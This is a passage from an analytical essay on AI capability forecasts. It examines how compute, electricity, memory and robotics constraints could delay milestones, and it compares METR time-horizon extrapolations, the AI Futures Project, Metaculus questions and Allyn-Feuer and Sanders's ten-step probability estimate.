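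The projected dates are already outdated. If recent models can finish tasks that take a person a week, as The Information has since reported, a one-month horizon is about two doublings away. At four months per doubling, it would arrive in 2027, before the slowdown in this scenario begins. Reports also suggest that OpenAI now plans to spend more on compute than it did in 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's internal forecast for its data-centre capacity in 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, compared with 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Higher spending now should bring early milestones forward, but it won't prevent a slowdown after 2028 unless spending keeps growing fast.

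### An example with a one-month task

A simple example shows why the timing of a slowdown matters. Suppose the 50% time horizon is 16 hours, the most that METR's older tests could measure reliably, and doubles every four months. A working month is about 167 hours, so the horizon needs

$$\log_2\frac{167}{16} \approx 3.4 \text{ doublings}$$

to reach one month. A working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven:

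| Growth in compute | Time to a one-month horizon | Time to a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Continues unchanged | 13.5 months | 28 months |
| Halves at once | 27 months | 56 months |
| Halves after a year | 15 months | 44 months |

If compute growth halves after a year, the one-month horizon arrives only six or seven weeks late, because most of the doublings needed to reach it have happened by then, but the one-year horizon arrives 16 months late. These figures are illustrative, since the starting point is uncertain and the four-month doubling time may not last.

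The same method can estimate how long a shortage of electricity would delay capability. If OpenAI had 12 GW by the end of 2027, its power capacity would be growing 2.5x a year. With 40% more computing from each watt every year, its compute would grow 3.5x a year. If slow grid connections limited growth in power to 1.5x a year, its compute would grow only 2.1x a year, and the horizon would double every 6.8 months instead of every four. The horizon would then take 23 months to grow from 16 hours to one month, about nine months longer than without the shortage.

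### Whether software can make up the difference

The main objection to these estimated delays is that software may keep improving without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that how fast software improves depends only on the compute available for experiments, not on the number or ability of researchers. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software and the better AI finds further improvements even faster, all on existing hardware.

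They estimate that software efficiency improves about 3.5x a year, though this figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2x to 37x. If software kept improving at 3.5x a year while training compute stayed the same, the time horizon would still double roughly every 14 or 15 months.

AI agents could also do much of the research. The version of the model that includes researchers gives labour a weight of two-thirds in software research and compute one-third. If compute growth fell from 4x to 2x a year, keeping the time horizon growing at the same rate would require the effective number of researchers to grow about 6.7x a year instead of 1.6x. A company can't hire people that fast, but it might be able to add AI agents fast enough. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on the time horizon, predicted substantial automation of AI research once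 the horizon reached tens of hours, which is roughly where it is now.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. This does not measure how much faster the research goes. More direct evidence comes from METR, which tentatively estimates that using AI in research caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If that is right, time horizon is already no longer strictly proportional to compute, but faster growth in spending may explain much of the acceleration instead.

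Agents that do research also need compute, both to run and to test their ideas. If a company already has more promising ideas than it can test, more ideas from agents won't help much. Agents could still save compute by choosing better experiments or finding bugs before an expensive run. In a 2025 paper, METR expected limits on compute to slow the growth of the time horizon "somewhat", with more investment in algorithms partly offsetting the slowdown. That still seems the most likely outcome, although research automation could now offset more of the slowdown than it could in 2025.

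### Scarce compute for training and for users

Users can run short of computing power even while training keeps growing. Epoch AI roughly estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about 10x a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with a fixed model was growing 3.4x. The price of renting AI chips had also risen about 30% that year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record capital spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand.

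A shortage of compute for users mainly raises prices and leads to usage limits. Epoch AI expects customers who need the best models to pay more, while everyone else moves to smaller ones. Small models improve quickly, so the quality available to ordinary users doesn't have to fall. The shortage may limit how many people can use a more capable model, but it doesn't stop a developer from training one.

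The two shortages are connected because developers divide the same chips between training models and serving users. Giving users more compute leaves less for research now but brings in revenue that can pay for more chips later. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

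Slower growth in compute could also leave a smaller share for training. Epoch AI assumed in a 2024 study that serving a model takes about as much compute as training it. If training compute grows 4x a year, serving last year's model takes a quarter as much compute as training this year's, which leaves 80% of the total for training. If it grows 2x a year, serving takes half as much as training, which leaves 67%. Training runs would then grow more slowly than total compute while that share fell, and the delays would be somewhat longer than in a forecast that assumes constant shares.

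## How published forecasts treat the three constraints

Most published forecasts of general AI give a date without separate estimates for memory, robots or electricity, but these constraints can still affect the date. Anyone who forecasts a general AI that does physical work has to guess when robots will be good enough, even if they don't state the guess. Electricity usually affects the date through the growth in computing power that the forecaster expects.

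### What the main forecasts predict

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, concentrates on a milestone it calls the automated coder, an AI that programs so well that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that the project moved its forecasts slightly closer again in August, and once more in November after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Disagreeing with the project, thezvi puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%, so the project's own figure is presumably higher.

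Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* deliberately gives no date for general AI. Epoch AI argues that benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI, and that nobody knows which of today's weaknesses more computing power will fix. One of these weaknesses, which is close to the memory problem, is that models can skim a long text but struggle to use its contents on hard problems. Epoch AI also lists energy shortages among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend before 2030, and expects physical research to advance less than digital research.

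The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the survey defined general AI as a system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median date is 2050, assuming general AI arrives before 2100. The panel considered that 80% likely, so the median without this assumption would be later. The definition doesn't require robots, but memory still matters for long jobs.

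Researchers' answers can depend heavily on the wording of the question. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) point out in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that AI researchers in a 2016 survey by the research group AI Impacts expected AI to master all human tasks before it mastered AI research. The two answers can't both be right, because AI research is a human task. Respondents in later AI Impacts surveys were more optimistic about general AI.

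The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027". Lee objects that it doesn't define AGI, so readers can't tell which constraints matter to the prediction or score it a year later. Some individual forecasts are more explicit about constraints. Khoja's depends on a breakthrough in memory, and Karpathy's is based on a longer list of faults.

The table also includes two questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. "Definition" means that the constraint matters only because of what the system has to be able to do:

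| Forecast | What it predicts | Latest date | Memory | Embodiment | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, April 2026), earlier since | Definition | No | Through compute growth |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | Trends to 2030 | None for general AI | Explicit, as an open question | Explicit, for research | Explicit |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI that does 90% of non-physical work | 2050 | Definition | No | No |
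| AI Impacts, 2016 survey | AI that does all human tasks | Sooner than AI research | Definition | Definition | No |
| *State of AI Report 2026* | "AGI", undefined | 2027 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | A system that passes four tests | September 2027 | No | No | No |
| Metaculus, first general AI | A system that passes four harder tests | November 2030 | No | Definition | No |
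| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost | 0.4% chance by 2043 | Explicit, as speed of learning | Explicit | Explicit |

### Compute in the AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's model projects effective compute year by year from trends in computing power, research staff and AI's contribution to research. In a reply to a reader, the project said it expects growth in compute and staff to slow in later years. The model therefore projects slower progress towards the automated coder from the early 2030s if it hasn't arrived by then. A shortage of electricity would change the forecast only if the forecasters lowered their projection for compute. In August they were still using projections from December 2025, though one of them, Brendan Halstead, had since raised his expectations for spending.

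The model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder requires. The project gets this in three ways, by extrapolating METR's time horizon, AI companies' revenue, or "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI. It prefers coding uplift, and in a simplified version of the model, the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially:

$$u(t) = 1 + (u_0 - 1)\, 2^{t/d}$$

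Here *u₀* is today's uplift and *d* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

The date depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. The same calculation gives spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04, a figure from a METR study that Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and autumn 2027 with an uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff. The forecasters were encouraged that their three methods produced similar dates, but the same people guessed the parameters for all three and accept that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

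Since August, the project has said that its forecasts assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. They therefore leave out government action to slow AI down, such as the pause on data centres in Texas, and presumably AI companies' own pauses for safety. A shortage of gas turbines would presumably still count as a constraint, since nobody can decide to end it overnight. The project's dates therefore aren't directly comparable with forecasts that allow for deliberate slowdowns.

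### Two versions of general AI on Metaculus

Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* sets out the criteria for what the site now calls "weakly general AI". The criteria for its harder question appear in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market. In both cases a single system has to meet every criterion. The forecasts are from 26 October 2026:

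| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test like that for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on working out what pronouns refer to, and reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | Score at least 75% in every subject of a large exam-style test, and 90% on average |
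| Programming | – | Solve 90% of interview-level problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assemble a model Ferrari using a robot |
| Median forecast | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Middle half of forecasts | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Forecasters | About 1,800 | About 1,900 |

The medians are three years and two months apart. The harder question also has a much tougher Turing test, so robots don't explain the whole gap. An AI that can chat convincingly may still fail when a judge questions it for two hours, looking for weaknesses. The programming and exam criteria probably add less to the gap, since today's models do well on such tests.

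The robotic task is also fairly modest. Developers can give the system suitable equipment and written instructions, and one successful demonstration is enough. The robot doesn't have to work reliably in unfamiliar homes or be mass-produced. An AI could meet this criterion years before robots did much of the world's physical work, so the 2030 date is a poor forecast of when that would happen.

The gap between two medians also isn't a forecast of the wait between the two events, because different people may have answered each question, at different times. Such comparisons can give inconsistent results. In a third Metaculus question, 357 forecasters expect superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI, which would be in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. The simplest way to measure how much delay forecasters expect from robotics would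 be to ask a question with the same criteria as the harder one, except for the model car.

The forecasts have also changed quickly. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) asks the harder question, and its median forecast in late October 2025 was June 2033. Over the following year, the median moved more than two and a half years earlier. Manifold's expected date for the same question is in 2036. That date is an average, and because the market allows dates up to 2100, a small chance of a very late arrival can pull it well past the median.

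### Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten odds

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the odds for each constraint separately and multiplied them. They were writing for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks at about human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that the AI must cost at most $25 an hour, including a robot body where the job needs one, and be in large-scale use by 2043.

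Each percentage in the table is the chance of a step succeeding if all the steps above it have succeeded:

| Step | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn jobs faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
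| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The steps for learning, robots, and chips and power together reduce the estimated probability by a factor of nine, from 3.6% to 0.4%. The cost step matters more than any other single step, since making it certain would raise the probability from 0.4% to 2.5%. If all four steps were certain, the probability would be about 23%, which is within the judges' range.

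Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought general AI was likely by 2100. They also thought AI as intelligent as a person might well exist by 2043 but be too expensive to transform the economy. Their result is therefore compatible with much earlier dates for AI that meets a looser definition.

### The steps compared with events since 2023

The cost step in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast has held up worst. They took the human brain as their best guide to how much computing a general AI needs, and estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. At 2023 prices, that much computing would cost about $1 million an hour. They gave an 80% chance that the true requirement was within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's.

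An agent that sends 500 requests to Claude Opus 5 over an eight-hour day costs about $5 to $30 an hour, depending on how much context it keeps. For the software tasks that agents can do, the cost is already near or below the $25 limit. A system that could do every job might need much more computing, but it would have to cost over 30,000 times as much to reach the original estimate. Greenblatt's figure for a human lifetime of learning, spread over 30 years, comes to about 3×10¹⁴ operations a second, less than a 300,000th of what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed.

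The 40% for learning also looks low, at least for some desk work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that people learn most jobs by trying, seeing what happens and trying again. An AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a person can. If AI had to learn every job this way, and the necessary hardware arrived only shortly before 2043, its training would last until about 2073. They suggested getting round this by simulating the work, recording people doing it, and having many copies of an AI practise in parallel.

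Developers have since used all three methods to some extent. Reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can mark has made models much better at programming, and robot companies train on hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings. These methods work best when results come quickly, so they have helped less with jobs such as running a shop. An AI that kept learning at work and shared what it learned with its other copies, as Patel expects, would largely solve the problem.

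For robots, 60% seems reasonable or even cautious. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories could build millions of humanoids a year within three years of a surge in demand. If they are right, a deadline of 2043 leaves enough time even if robots aren't good enough until the late 2030s.

The 46% for chips and power depends on how much computing a general AI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that about 100,000 silicon wafers would be easy to make and a billion nearly impossible. But an AI that costs less than $25 an hour to run probably doesn't need an enormous amount of computing, so 46% seems low if the cost step has already succeeded. Replacing billions of workers would still take a lot of chips.

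Events provide less evidence about the last five steps. Texas and OpenAI have both paused some activity, but a pause counts as a derailment in this calculation only if it delays general AI beyond 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60% chance of avoiding derailment by any of war, pandemic or depression. If the risk were spread evenly over the years, the time that has already passed would raise this to about 66%. But they expected the risk of war to grow as general AI came closer, so the increase should be smaller.

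As an illustration, raising the learning step to 70%, and the cost step and the chips-and-power step to 80% each, would give an overall probability of 6%, fifteen times the original estimate. That is still low because there are so many steps. Ten steps with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all succeeding.

### Combining constraints that depend on each other

Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that developers solve long-term memory by a certain date, a 0.5 chance that robots are good enough by then, and a 0.9 chance that there is enough electricity. If the three are independent, the chance of all of them is:

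$$0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.315$$

If they aren't independent, these three numbers only set limits:

$$\max(0,\; p_1 + p_2 + p_3 - 2) \;\le\; P(\text{all three}) \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2, p_3)$$

Given these three estimates, the chance of getting all three could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. It can't exceed 0.5, the chance of good robots alone, and it would be that high if memory and electricity were always available whenever the robots were. The chances of failure are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. If no two failures happened together, the chance of at least one would be their sum, 0.9, leaving 0.1 for complete success.

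Some factors would help or hinder progress on several constraints at once. If AI takes over much of AI research, it could speed up work on both memory and robots, and a collapse in investment would hurt all three areas. Other factors would make progress on one constraint hinder progress on another. A form of memory that needs much more computing would make an electricity shortage more likely, and data centres compete with robot factories for electricians and money. The shared factors seem stronger, so the true figure is probably above 0.315, but nobody has measured this.

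One solution is to estimate the chance of each step assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. If the chance of solving memory were 0.7, solving it raised the chance of good robots to 0.6, and both together raised the chance of enough electricity to 0.95, the chance of all three would be 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.95, or about 0.40. Multiplying these conditional chances is correct however strongly the steps depend on each other.

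Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used this method, and they acknowledge that a calculation with ten steps is "almost fated to produce low odds". They say it could be unfair if it used ordinary odds instead of conditional ones or overlooked other routes to the same result, but they believe they avoided both errors. For instance, they assumed that a world close to general AI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than the world does today.

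The forecasters may not have adjusted the probabilities of later steps enough for the success of earlier ones. Estimating the later steps requires imagining a world that already has cheap human-level AI and plenty of robots, and it is easy to slip back into judging the world as it is now. If their ten figures were unconditional probabilities, the chance of all ten steps succeeding could be anything from zero to 16%. Overlooking a way to complete a step can matter just as much. If a step has two independent routes, each with a 40% chance of success, its overall chance is 64%.

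### Extending a trend or modelling each constraint

Extending a capability trend avoids the multiplication. METR's time horizon kept doubling while models had fixed weights, high-bandwidth memory was scarce and data centres waited years for grid connections, so its growth rate already includes any delay these caused. Adding years to the extrapolation for the same constraints at the same severity would count them twice.

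But the trend can't reflect a constraint that hasn't had much effect yet. Many sites can supply 150 MW for a training run, but there may be none that can supply 10 GW. A weakness can also become more important as everything else improves. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Halstead suspects that poor judgement and alignment (whether AI does what its developers intend) could become the bottleneck for automated coding. These problems already reduce coding uplift, so the trend should reflect them. But if they improve more slowly than technical skill, they will limit a growing share of the possible gains, and the trend will slow. Poor memory could have the same effect as agents take on longer projects.

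Trends also mislead when they measure something easier than the goal. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when self-driving cars would arrive. Twenty-seven had proved too optimistic, and it was too early to judge the other four. They chose the list to make this point, so it isn't a fair sample of technology forecasts, but it shows that an impressive demonstration can be far from a reliable product.

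Modelling each constraint separately has the opposite weakness of making workarounds easy to miss. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare developing a new technology to finding a way through a foggy forest, where one blocked path doesn't show that there is no way through. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast of electricity for AI in North America was too low, perhaps partly because developers found quicker sources of power than a grid connection. Similarly, written notes have let AI agents do longer tasks even though continual learning remains unsolved.

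Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic. Todd's own projections of the trend to the end of 2026 were also too low. These errors are a reason to distrust forecasts that add long delays to near-term software progress, but they are little evidence about whether electricity will run short in 2030.

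The trend is probably the better guide to the next year or two of computer work, because there are many measurements and the known bottlenecks were present throughout. Robot production has barely begun, so there is no long trend to extend, and the time it takes to build factories and make parts is the better guide. For computer work in the 2030s, a forecaster can combine the two methods by extending the trend but adjusting any input whose growth is likely to change, as Whitfill and colleagues did with compute.
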